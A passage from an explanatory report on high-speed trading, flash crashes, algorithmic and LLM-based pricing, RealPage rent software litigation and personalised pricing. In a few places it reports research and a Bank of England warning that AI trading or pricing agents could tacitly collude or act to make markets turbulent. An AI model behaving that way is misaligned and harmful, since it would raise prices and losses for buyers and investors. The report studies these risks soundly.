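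The decision does not prove that a delay will make options cheaper. The judges asked whether the SEC had acted reasonably on the evidence it had, which is a deferential test. Much of that evidence came from smaller market makers that would benefit, and nobody has yet done a study of options like the London study of shares. The judges also wrote that investors lose more than $5 billion a year to latency arbitrage, but the London researchers extrapolated from one exchange to estimate losses "on the order of" $5 billion for the world's share markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

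IEX planned to open its options exchange later in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026). In October, OCC (2026), the clearing house for US options, announced it would settle the exchange's trades.

### What investors gained from automation

Into the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at dealers' desks still handled most financial trades. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move to electronic markets has, on the whole, made trading cheaper. They cite Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), who studied the New York Stock Exchange's switch to automatic price quotes in 2003. The exchange switched a few shares at a time, so the researchers could compare shares that had switched with those that had not. Automated trading increased after the switch, and spreads on large companies' shares narrowed.

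Most of the fall in trading costs came from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Investors gained a good deal from replacing people with computers, but this is not evidence that they gain from making the fastest computers faster. A fund that went back to telephone brokers would probably give up more than the half a basis point it was trying to save. It could instead move to batch auctions, where it would still trade by computer but avoid the speed races.

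Investors' own order-splitting algorithms can also set off races. When such a program places a standing order at an attractive price, fast firms may compete to trade with it even though nothing has changed elsewhere. In about 12% of the London races, the best price had just moved in a way that fits this pattern. Slower firms supplied 71% of the standing orders in the wider group of races that followed a price change, compared with 58% in races overall. So a fund may lose to fast traders partly because of how its own software places orders.

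### Flash crashes

Choosing another venue doesn't protect an investor from a sudden collapse in prices, because every venue takes its prices from the same market. The best-known example of this indirect exposure is the American flash crash of 6 May 2010.

In September 2010, the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, published a joint account of the flash crash of 6 May that year. The market was already nervous that afternoon when a large fund manager began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Share indices fell by a further 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

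The algorithm at the start of this episode belonged to an investor, not to a high-frequency firm. Off-exchange trading also failed when people needed it, because dealers who normally filled small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges, adding to the selling there.

Anyone who held their shares that afternoon suffered no lasting loss. The losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, including some who had left standing instructions to sell if the price fell to a certain level. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from what the securities had been worth moments earlier, but trades at less extreme prices stood.

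American exchanges now pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too fast. A rule like this protects people who can't avoid high-speed trading, whereas a slower exchange helps only those who choose to use it.

A newer worry is that trading programs based on machine learning could behave alike, or in ways their owners did not intend. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, warned that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and then all sell in a crisis. It added that a model could learn that turbulent markets are profitable and act to make them more likely. The committee presented these as possible future risks. It also saw benefits, including markets that respond more efficiently to new information.

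If such a crisis came, switching brokers would do little to protect a saver. Trading less often would help, because a price that falls and recovers within the hour hurts only those who sell in between. A longer slump would affect everyone who owns shares.

### Who pays, and how much

For a saver, the everyday cost of latency arbitrage is tiny. If she has £50,000 in a pension fund that replaces half its holdings in a year, the fund sells £25,000 of shares on her behalf and buys £25,000 of others. At 0.53 basis points, latency arbitrage costs her about £2.70 a year, or about £1.10 on the study's narrowest definition of a race and £6.50 on its widest. Aquilina and colleagues say that households need not worry about the cost when they plan their savings. Savers can't avoid it themselves, since a fund manager chooses where to trade.

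A large fund loses more money to the races, but the loss is still a small part of its trading costs. A fund that trades £1 billion of shares would lose about £53,000, out of roughly £317,000 in spread costs. Its traders and brokers can reduce the loss without leaving the market by sending orders to auctions or slower exchanges.

Smaller market makers have the least room to avoid the speed race. In London, firms outside the top six tried to cancel their standing orders in about 8% of the races involving those orders, compared with 35% for the top six. When another firm won, the price moved against them by more than the spread they had earned, and they lost about £1.90 on every £10,000 traded. Market makers can't wait for the closing auction, because their business is to offer prices all day.

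In the comments that the Eleventh Circuit relied on, one options market maker said it spent $10 million or more a year on faster technology, which reduced its losses to latency arbitrage but did not end them. Another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had forced it out of options market making.

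## Does one firm's pricing algorithm push its rivals to adopt one?

When a competitor starts setting prices with software, shops, hotels and petrol stations may feel a milder version of the pressure that drove Volant Trading out of options market making. Evidence from real prices and laboratory markets only partly supports the usual argument that they have no choice but to do the same, though it is easy to construct numerical examples in which the argument holds. One petrol chain ended up slightly better off after it began watching its rivals less closely.

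### What the software does

A pricing program collects rivals' prices, applies a rule to them and posts the resulting price. The seller may write the rule, for example "10 cents below the cheapest rival, but never less than cost plus 5%". Other programs find a rule by trying different prices and keeping the ones that earn most. Both kinds react faster than a person can. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, cite a vendor that promises to react to competitors within 90 seconds. Petrol station managers often used to check competitors' prices once a day, on the way to work, and then change their own by hand.

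Simple pricing rules can go wrong when they respond to each other. In 2011, one Amazon seller of a book about flies set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round of repricing raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached nearly $24 million.

### Why refusing looks impossible

Suppose that two sellers who set prices by hand earn 10 each. If one buys a pricing program, it takes customers from the other and earns 14, while its rival earns 6. If both buy one, the result depends on the programs. They may keep undercutting each other, which leaves each seller with 8. They may instead match every price cut so quickly that cutting isn't worthwhile, in which case prices rise and each seller earns 12.

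| One seller's profit | Rival prices by hand | Rival adopts, price war follows | Rival adopts, competition softens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices by hand | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Adopts the software | 14 | 8 | 12 |

In every column, a seller earns more by adopting, so neither can profitably refuse. In the price war, both earn 8. They would each earn 10 if both gave up the software, but the first to readopt it would then earn 14. If competition softens, both gain at buyers' expense.

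Once a seller's rival has adopted the software, refusing it costs the seller 2 in the price war and 6 in the softer market. So the pressure to adopt is greater when the software is worse for buyers.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 6 that a manual seller earns when facing an adopter. If it earned 13 instead, it would do better to refuse the software whether or not its rival adopted it, and the rival could remain the only user.

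### When one seller is faster

Brown and MacKay's earlier *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019) gives a reason to doubt the figure of 6. They collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed its prices once a day, and two changed theirs early on Sunday mornings. After one of the Sunday retailers changed a price, the two fastest changed their prices for the same product 13% and 34% more often than usual over the next three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the Sunday retailers about 30% more.

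Their model shows how such a gap can arise. Let each seller's sales equal 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price, and let costs be zero. If the sellers set prices at the same time, each charges 1, sells 1 and earns 1. Neither can earn more by changing only its own price.

Now one of the sellers gets software that responds to any price change at once. Its most profitable response to a rival's price p is (1 + p)/2, so it matches half of every price change. When the slow seller cuts its price by 0.20, the fast one cuts by 0.10, and the slow seller wins only half the customers it otherwise would. Because cutting its price is now less worthwhile and raising it less costly, the slow seller does best by charging 1.50, and the fast one responds with 1.25.

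The slow seller then sells 0.75 and earns 1.125, while the fast one sells 1.25 and earns about 1.56. Both earn more than the 1 they each started with, without agreeing on anything or punishing each other. This only requires the slow seller to see that its rival will follow.

If the slow seller buys software that is just as fast, the two are back to setting prices simultaneously and earn 1 each, so it does better to stay slow. In a milder example, where the fast seller reprices twice as often as the slow one, Brown and MacKay calculate that one of two equally fast sellers would give up as much as 8% of its profit to become the slow one. In this model, adoption stops after the first firm. The five retailers did keep their different speeds for a year and a half, although old computer systems and marketing habits could also explain that.

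The result changes if both sellers commit to rules that depend on each other's price and can't quickly be rewritten. Suppose each charges 1 plus a third of the other's price. Both then charge 1.50 and earn 1.5 each, as much as they would in a cartel. A slow seller earning 1.125 would then gain by adopting an algorithm. But many other pairs of rules are also stable, so the model shows only that this outcome is possible.

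*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* shows how a single fast firm that sticks to its pricing rule over many periods can push up a slower rival's price by threatening to undercut the rival before it can respond. This works even if the rival considers only its current profit and, in some versions of the model, even if it sees only its own prices and profits. Buyers can end up worse off than under a cartel. The paper is purely theoretical, though, and the fast firm forces its rival to raise its price, which the rival can do without buying any software.

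### Programs that teach themselves

Much of the worry about pricing software goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano and three other economists. They simulated a market in which simple learning programs competed as sellers, instructed only to seek profit. After a very large number of rounds, the programs usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. If the researchers made one program cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and prices climbed back over the following rounds.

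Critics, including Den Boer and colleagues in 2022, replied that learning of this kind takes far too long to work in a real market. Later work has weakened this objection. A firm can train its program in simulation before using it, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on large language models reached high prices quickly. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went.

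Pricing programs may raise prices above the competitive level without tracking their rivals. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) studied sellers that repeatedly estimate how their own price affects their own sales, ignoring competitors, and charge whatever looks most profitable. Prices ended up above the competitive level, and sometimes reached the monopoly level, when the sellers began by experimenting in similar price ranges, either all above the competitive level or all below it. Roughly, if everyone's price rises together, each seller loses few customers and concludes that its buyers don't mind paying more. Simulations based on a real rental market gave similar results.

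Every seller in these simulations already uses a program. The simulations therefore help to show what adopters might earn together, the 8 or the 12 in the game, but not what a seller who refused would earn.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for German petrol stations that had not adopted pricing software, which became widely available to them in 2017. A transparency law requires the stations to report their prices, so researchers and rivals can follow every change. However, nobody publishes a list of the stations that bought the software.

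The researchers therefore inferred adoption from stations' pricing behaviour, using a method that two of them describe in a shorter article (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They looked for sudden shifts in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these four measures shifted within the same four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met the test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

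A station might buy pricing software because its local market is already changing, which would make the software's effect look larger than it is. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for encouragement from headquarters, which should depend less on conditions at any one station.

By this method, adoption raised margins, the gap between price and cost, by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor had no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. An early draft by Assad estimated the increase at 28% for markets with two stations, so the size of the increase is less certain than the pattern. Once every station in a market had adopted, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately,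 but no more likely to follow a price rise.

When only one of two neighbouring stations adopted the software, margins stayed about the same. The manual station avoided the collapse in margins that the 6 in the game would suggest, but gave up its share of the 40%. Its refusal alone kept petrol cheaper for both stations' customers.

The study measured margins, not profits, and a manual station could keep its margin on each litre while selling fewer litres. The test for adoption will also have misclassified some stations, and it can't show whether neighbours were using the same program.

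### What people did when they could refuse

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* also shows what each seller in its laboratory market earned by delegating or refusing. Of the 300 participants, 100 could let the algorithm set their prices for a whole game, 100 could only take its advice, and 100 had no algorithm. Pairs of participants competed for 60 simulated buyers, each willing to pay up to 4.

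These were the average profits per round among people who could hand over full control:

| | Seller who delegates | Seller who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Both delegate | 120 | – |
| One delegates | 57 | 95 |
| Neither delegates | – | 50 |

Because all buyers go to the cheaper seller, these profits imply average prices of 4 when both delegated, about 2.5 when one did and about 1.7 when neither did. As in the adoption game, delegating earned more whether the rival delegated (120 against 95) or not (57 against 50). Even so, people refused in about 47% of decisions in this version, compared with only about 18% when they received recommendations they could override. Across the two versions and the five games, the refusal rate ranged from 14% to 55%.

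One reason people refused to delegate is that those who delegated alone could be exploited. The program charged 4 until its rival undercut it, dropped to 1 as a punishment, and went back to 4 once both had charged 1. In 44 of 127 mixed pairs, the person who had refused exploited this by alternating between two prices. They charged 3, took all 60 buyers and earned 180, then charged 1 alongside the program and earned 30. That averages 105 a round, less than the 120 they would have earned by always charging 4, but it leaves the person who delegated with only 15. The researchers think these players wanted to beat their opponent more than they wanted the money. Managers who answer to shareholders may or may not be less spiteful.

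The 50 for two refusers is also suspect. In the version without any algorithm, the average price was 2.77, which comes to about 83 for each seller. People who turned down the software seem to have competed harder than people who were never offered it. Compared with 83, a refuser whose rival delegated did better, at 95, and the lone delegator did worse, at 57.

Before deciding, participants also saw results from an earlier experiment in which Tobias Werner assigned the software to sellers instead of letting them choose. Sellers earned about 2,120 each when both had the software and 1,313 each when neither did. When only one had it, that seller earned 1,190 and its rival earned 1,577. Given these figures, a seller earns most by making the same choice as its rival.

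When people could override the algorithm's recommendations, the choice of whether to use it had less effect on earnings. Each member of a pair earned 69 when both used it, 70 when both refused it, and about 61 when only one used it, though few pairs both refused.

### When competitors buy the same program

Competing sellers often buy their software from the same supplier, as the landlords who used RealPage did. On the Las Vegas Strip, hotel groups adopted a program now called GuestRev one after another. According to guests who sued, Caesars began using it in 2004, Wynn in 2008, Treasure Island by about 2010, and the Hard Rock and the Cosmopolitan by 2014. The hotels may have adopted it under pressure from rivals, or each may simply have found it useful. The sequence fits both explanations, and the court did not have to decide which was right.

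GuestRev, a pricing program for hotels, recommends room prices at least once a day, and a hotel can set it to "autopilot" so that the prices go straight into its booking system. Hotel guests who sued said that the vendor advertised a 90% acceptance rate, and argued that the hotels' licences, taken together, had pushed up prices. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their case.

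The judges held that federal antitrust law requires a link between the agreement plaintiffs challenge and a restraint on competition. The hotels had bought their licences independently and did not have to accept the software's prices, although only staff with special permission could override them. The guests had not alleged that the vendor used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and they had dropped their appeal on the claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software. The judges wrote that such an agreement would undoubtedly be illegal. The law firm Skadden's review, *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*, calls this the first appellate decision on algorithmic pricing software. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

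After *Gibson*, hotels in the western states that the court covers can generally license the same program as their neighbours, provided that they don't agree to follow it or share confidential data through it. If shared software does soften competition, federal law there still lets a hotel keep much of what it gains by adopting the program.

California's own law is stricter. AB 325, in force since January 2026, amends the state's main antitrust statute to forbid using or distributing a shared pricing method as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not. It also makes it easier to start a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the sellers.

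AB 325 also bars anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing program from coercing others into adopting the program's recommended price. A vendor that threatened to cut off a hotel for overriding too many prices would be an obvious target. The Act doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to decide subtler cases, such as a contract that requires a written reason for every override.

This gives a firm some protection against its supplier or business partners. It doesn't protect a shop whose rival runs its own fast program, because only one firm uses that program and nobody is telling the shop to adopt a recommended price. So the coercion in Brown and MacKay's model would probably be legal in California.

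### A petrol chain that left

The closest thing to a direct test of what happens when a firm opts out came from an antitrust case in Australia. Until the case, the country's five big petrol retailers sent their stations' prices every 15 or 30 minutes to Informed Sources, a data company, and in return could see one another's prices. Drivers had no access to this data. The competition authority sued in 2014, and under the settlement one of the five chains left the platform. Informed Sources then began collecting that chain's prices itself and passing them to the other four. The chain that left was now the only one of the five that could not quickly see its rivals' prices.

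Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, compared prices before and after. The chain began to change its prices less often than its rivals, and its margin rose by 5.9 cents a litre. The other four raised theirs by 3.4 cents. Both increases were around 50%. The chain's market share fell by a third, while its rivals' shares grew by an average of 45%.

Its profit nevertheless rose by about 4%, because the higher margin slightly more than made up for the lost customers. Its rivals' profits rose by 38–77%. This closely matches Brown and MacKay's prediction that a slow seller among fast ones charges more, sells less and earns a little more than before. By the exit-cost formula, the chain's cost of leaving was slightly negative, while drivers paid higher prices.

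The profit figures come from a model of where drivers buy petrol rather than company accounts, and a modest error could turn the 4% gain into a loss. The chain also gave up a stream of data, which is not quite the same as refusing to use a pricing program. It was large enough for its rivals to notice and respond when it kept its price high. A single independent station that did the same would probably just lose customers.

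The evidence that refusing to automate costs a firm money is therefore fairly weak. The best of it concerns a gain that the firm misses, such as the 15% increase in margins in Germany. There is much less evidence that a manual seller ends up poorer than before because its rival has automated, and none of these studies measured this for small sellers, who seem the most likely to suffer. The options market makers did lose money by being slow, but a faster firm could take thousands of their standing offers, whereas a driver who spots an out-of-date petrol price buys only one tank.

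## Can renters and shoppers avoid prices set by software?

Moving home is harder than driving to another petrol station, so it matters more to a tenant than to a driver whether competing sellers use the same pricing software. Most American renters can still find a home that RealPage's programs don't price, although in a few suburbs nearly every large building uses them. Estimates of the average amount the shared software adds to rent range from about $25 to $70 a month. Shoppers can usually avoid prices based on their personal data by paying the shelf price in a shop, but online they may not know when a price is personalized.

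### How the software arrives at a rent

RealPage has sold two main kinds of rent software. The first is YieldStar, which it offered from the 2000s, and its successor, AI Revenue Management, launched in 2020. The second is Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought from its main competitor in December 2017.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, use RealPage's own documents to reconstruct YieldStar's method. The program first compares a building's available flats with forecast demand to decide whether the rent should rise, fall or stay the same. It then uses rent data pooled from many landlords to estimate how strongly renters react to price, which determines the size of the change. The manager sees a recommended rent for each type of flat and length of lease, with one button to accept the rates and another to review them.

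How strongly renters respond to a rent increase (the elasticity of demand) depends on whether other buildings raise their rents too. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a 1% rise at one building drives away about 3.3% of its tenants, because they can move next door, while a 1% rise at all the large buildings at once drives away only about 1.3%. A program that uses the single building's figure will recommend a competitive rent, but if it uses the figure for all its customers together, it will recommend roughly what a cartel would charge. RealPage has not published enough detail to show which figure its rent-setting software uses.

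Managers can reject RealPage's rent recommendations but reportedly accept 80–90% of them. According to a December 2024 brief by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, the Justice Department alleges that RealPage worked to keep that rate high by pushing customers to turn on a setting that accepts recommendations automatically. The department also alleges that managers who rejected a recommendation had to give a business reason, separately for each floor plan.

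Landlords rarely drop the software altogether. RealPage reported that about 96.5% of its customers renewed in 2019. Many may have been satisfied, but Calder-Wang and Kim point out that landlords who adopt such a system often have to reorganise their staff around it, which is hard to undo.

### Rents in bad years and good ones

Pricing software can change rents by helping each landlord react faster to the market, or by leading landlords to price as if they were one company. To separate the two effects, Calder-Wang and Kim studied yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had bought software, and when. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million flats, and about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the flats used the software.

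In a downturn, a manager who sets rents by hand may keep asking last year's rent and end up with empty flats, while a program cuts the rent at once. If software simply adjusts rents faster, landlords who use it should therefore charge less than their neighbours in bad years and more in good ones. If it coordinates rents between landlords, they should charge more than their neighbours, or at least no less, in every year.

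In 2009, during the recession, buildings using pricing software charged about 4% less than comparable buildings without it. From 2015 to 2018 they charged 2–3% more and had slightly more empty flats. The lower rents of 2009 are good evidence that the software helps landlords adjust rents faster. The higher rents of the recovery could come from faster adjustment or from coordination between landlords.

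Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods within the same city. Where the share of flats using the rent-setting program YieldStar was ten percentage points higher, YieldStar buildings charged about 0.4% more and had lower occupancy. Where the share using LRO, another such program, was ten points higher, LRO buildings charged about 0.7% more and also had lower occupancy. Faster pricing alone should move rent and occupancy in the same direction, so higher rents with lower occupancy point towards coordination. However, higher running costs in some neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern.

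Finally, Calder-Wang and Kim ran a formal test in ten cities. They estimated how renters choose between homes and used this to calculate the markup, the gap between rent and cost, that each landlord would want. They did this twice, first assuming that each landlord maximised its own profit, then assuming that all users of the same program maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gave two sets of implied costs. The costs implied by the right assumption should be unrelated to facts that affect only the markup, such as how many similar buildings stand nearby.

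From 2009 to 2017, a model in which landlords using the same pricing software maximised their joint profit fitted better than one in which each maximised its own, both for YieldStar users and for LRO users. The test showed no clear sign that the two groups coordinated with each other.

Calder-Wang and Kim's evidence is much weaker on intentions than on rents. They never saw the algorithm, and they note that a program that ignores rivals' reactions, much like the sellers Baek and colleagues simulated, could also push rents up. Their data end before RealPage launched AI Revenue Management.

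### $25, $53 or $70 a month

The paper, dated 18 February 2026, estimates that coordination added $25 a month to the average software-priced rent in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim's slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference six days later give $53 for the same year, using the same model. The $25 estimate assumes that YieldStar's customers coordinated among themselves and LRO's among themselves, while the two groups competed. The $53 estimate assumes that all of RealPage's customers coordinated as one group after it bought LRO.

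The $25 figure is better supported for 2019. When Calder-Wang and Kim tested for full coordination among all RealPage customers after the purchase, the result was not statistically significant. RealPage said in 2024 that the two products had no access to each other's databases. Rents also did not rise noticeably where the purchase should have mattered most. The $53 figure could be more accurate for later years, because RealPage planned to retire both older products by the end of 2024.

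RealPage's figures imply that its software prices about 4.2 million flats. At $25 each, that comes to $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion a year, which does not match its monthly total.

The Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at $70 a month in 2023, or 4% of rent. Its economists took coordination for granted, relying on an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. They used a standard formula for the most profitable rent, in which e is the elasticity without its minus sign:

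rent = cost × e / (e − 1)

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) sets the price elasticity of demand at 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all apartments together. For landlords using the same pricing program, it uses an average of the two, weighted by the group's market share. If the program prices 20% of a city's apartments, the elasticity is 4.22. A rent of $1,750 then implies a cost of about $1,335, and a landlord acting alone would charge about $1,687, so coordination adds about $63. If the program prices 40% of the apartments, coordination adds about $145 at the same rent.

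The cost varies greatly between cities. It exceeded $100 a month in six large metropolitan areas, and Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Atlanta renters* (2024) reported the council's figure of $181 for Atlanta.

The council's $70 estimate is probably higher than Calder-Wang and Kim's $25 because the council used a shortcut for the group's elasticity. Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how tenants move between individual buildings, which is more work and probably more reliable. The council also used 2023 rents, which were higher. Out-of-date elasticities do not explain the difference. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised theirs to 3.26 and 1.30, and putting these into the council's formula would raise its estimate, from $63 to about $106 in the 20% example.

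### The argument that the effect is small

*Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, argues that landlords gain little from coordinating. It accepts that the software raised rents by roughly 1.5%, and attributes the small size of the increase to most buildings being nearly full. American apartments were 94.3% occupied in February 2026. A full building can't take in tenants who leave a more expensive one, so it puts little pressure on that building's rent even when the two compete, and an agreement to stop competing changes little.

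They also argue that rent software can lower rents. A landlord who sees that a rival has many empty flats may cut rents to fill up first. A landlord with better forecasts also has less reason to keep a flat empty in the hope of finding a richer tenant.

The point about full buildings is persuasive, but it offers little comfort to renters, who pay high rents in a full city whether or not landlords coordinate. The claim about lower rents has less support. It comes from a theoretical model and computer experiments, and it implies that software should fill buildings, but Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings using the software had more empty flats than their neighbours in most years after the recession. Froeb and Tschantz, two of the four people making these arguments, have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

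Lawyers in the renters' class action used higher estimates to divide the settlement money, putting overcharges at 2% to 13%, depending on the city. ProPublica reported that prosecutors cited a landlord that raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. Nobody can tell how much of that increase the software caused without knowing how rents changed in similar buildings over the same months.

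### What a renter can do

Most renters have alternatives. RealPage's software prices about 10% of American rented homes, 21% of those in apartment blocks, and over 30% of those in buildings with at least 20 flats. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that 79% of households leaving a building in their database because of its rent would choose a home outside the database, such as a small block or a house.

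But the national figure hides large local differences. These are the shares of the large, professionally managed buildings in their data that used pricing software in 2019:

| Area | Buildings using software | All buildings in the data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine, California | 72 | 78 | 92% |
| Redmond, near Seattle | 43 | 65 | 66% |
| Seattle metropolitan area | 573 | 1,331 | 43% |
| Charlotte metropolitan area | 229 | 546 | 42% |
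| Milwaukee metropolitan area | 13 | 400 | 3% |

A renter in Milwaukee can easily find a large building where rents are set by hand. In Irvine she would have only six to choose from, and any of them might be full or in the wrong school district. She could still rent a house there, or live in another suburb and commute by car.

A renter also has to know which buildings use the software, and landlords have had little reason to tell her. The class-action settlement has made it somewhat easier to find out, because its website lists the qualifying buildings. All of them had a RealPage licence at some time between October 2018 and November 2025, though some may have dropped the software since.

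Whether a renter saves money by leaving a software-priced building depends on the local premium. If moving costs $1,500 and saves her $25 a month, she needs five years to recover the cost. At Atlanta's premium of $181 a month, she would need a little over eight months. A renter who is moving anyway has no extra switching cost and can choose a hand-priced building when two are otherwise alike. Rents from 2009 suggest that in a recession she might do better in a software-priced one.

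She would probably save less than these figures imply. When a large building raises its rent, some applicants turn to the hand-priced block across the street, and its owner can then charge more too. The Council of Economic Advisers expects this effect to be stronger where it is hard to build new homes. Neither the council nor Calder-Wang and Kim measured this effect, which is one reason both call their totals a lower bound.

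### Lawsuits without a verdict

No court has found that RealPage or its customers broke the law, and most of the cases so far have ended in settlements. The Justice Department's settlement lets RealPage keep recommending rents but restricts the data it can use. According to Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, a legal guide, the software may use only a landlord's own data and public information when it calculates a rent. RealPage may train its models on competitors' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old. It must also remove features that limit price cuts.

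Renters gain some protection against landlords copying their rivals' confidential rents, but pricing software can still follow the rents those rivals advertise.

Ten states had joined the department's lawsuit and stayed out of the settlement. A court rejected RealPage's attempt to have their case thrown out, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). The District of Columbia has a separate case, but a judge cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Monterose's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* (2026).

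Renters will get little from the $359.9 million class settlements. Lawyers' fees and other approved costs leave about $222 million, IBTimes UK reported, before the expense of handling claims. That is a little more than $50 for each of 4.2 million flats, covering seven years of rent. An overcharge of $25 a month would have come to about $2,100 over those years. Many renters will not claim, which will raise the payments to those who do. The lawsuit continues against RealPage and the landlords that have not settled.

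### Bans on rent software

Some states and cities have gone further than the courts. California, New York, Philadelphia and Seattle had all passed laws against rent-setting software by November 2025, according to The Independent's *DOJ touts victory for renters as deal is reached over 'secret algorithm'*.

New York's law is the broadest test so far of whether a state can keep software out of rent-setting. One part bars anyone from helping landlords coordinate, for example by licensing them software that helps them do it. Another bars landlords from setting rents based on such software's recommendations. RealPage sued, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing the part aimed at landlords.

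The judge reasoned that a software recommendation is commercial speech, which the US Constitution partly protects, and that the law did not distinguish between software using public data and software using private data. The rule aimed at software suppliers still stands, and private plaintiffs can still sue landlords, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026). The attorney general asked the judge to reconsider in October, and RealPage opposed the request (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026).

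From 1 July 2027, New Jersey's FAIR Act will bar landlords from paying for a service that coordinates rents through parallel pricing and the use of competitors' private information. This focus may make the law harder to challenge. Jersey City's ordinance also covers software that draws on public databases, but the state law may override it.

Under the New Jersey law, a landlord could still charge a rent that software calculated from advertised prices. A tenant who objects to any use of software would have to find a landlord who sets rents without it. A tenant who objects only to coordinated rents would benefit without moving, provided that landlords obey the law.

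### Prices for one person

Rent software typically recommends a price for a flat regardless of who applies. With personalised pricing, the seller uses data about a customer, such as her location, browsing history or likely income, to guess the most she would pay and set a price for her.

Two shoppers want a kettle that costs the shop $20. One would pay up to $40 and the other up to $35. If the shop has to charge both the same price, it does best at $35 and makes a $30 profit. If it can tell from its data which shopper is which, it can charge them $40 and $35 and make $35, with the extra $5 coming from the first shopper.

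If the keener shopper is willing to pay $60, the best single price is $60, and the other shopper goes without a kettle. With personalised prices, the shop sells the other shopper a kettle for $35, and the keener shopper still pays $60. So personalised pricing can help people with less to spend, though the shop keeps most of the gain. Competition limits what the shop can charge if shoppers compare prices.

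### The Instacart test

The best-known evidence on prices that differ between shoppers comes from a December 2025 investigation of Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, by Consumer Reports and two campaign groups. IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026) summarises the results. Nearly 400 volunteers in four cities priced identical baskets from the same stores at the same time. At least two shoppers saw different prices for 74% of the items. The gap reached 23% on some products, and a box of Wheat Thins had five prices at one Safeway supermarket in Seattle.

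Because the volunteers shopped at the same moment, neither the time of day nor the choice of store can explain the price gaps. Instacart said the gaps came from randomised tests, in which a company shows different prices to groups picked by chance and watches what sells. Personalised pricing could also produce such gaps. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need to know whether people with particular incomes, addresses or shopping habits consistently saw higher prices.

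The cost to a household also depends on whether prices vary at random or by its willingness to pay. Consumer Reports estimated that the variations could amount to $1,200 a year for a household of four. If the software set prices at random for each order, overpayments and underpayments would mostly cancel out over a year, but a household it had marked as willing to pay more would overpay on every order.

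Instacart called the price differences negligible, but ended the pricing programme within days of the report, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating. Even before that, shoppers could avoid the differences by going to the supermarket, where a shelf label shows everyone the same price. For someone without a car or with small children at home, the trip may well be a bigger burden than paying a few extra cents for crackers.

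### How common is it?

The evidence that companies can personalise prices is stronger than the evidence that they do. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that firms selling tools for personalising prices had at least 250 clients, including grocery and clothing shops, but did not say how many of those clients charged different people different prices. Consumer Reports found that Kroger, a supermarket chain, built profiles of individual shoppers that included guesses about their income. However, a shop can use such a profile to choose coupons or advertisements without changing a price.

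Lawyers and legislators often call personalized pricing widespread or growing, usually without a count. A count would require sending many shoppers with different histories to the same page at the same time, across many shops. A shopper can compare her price with the one on a friend's phone, but a difference could come from the shop testing prices at random.

### Notices and bans

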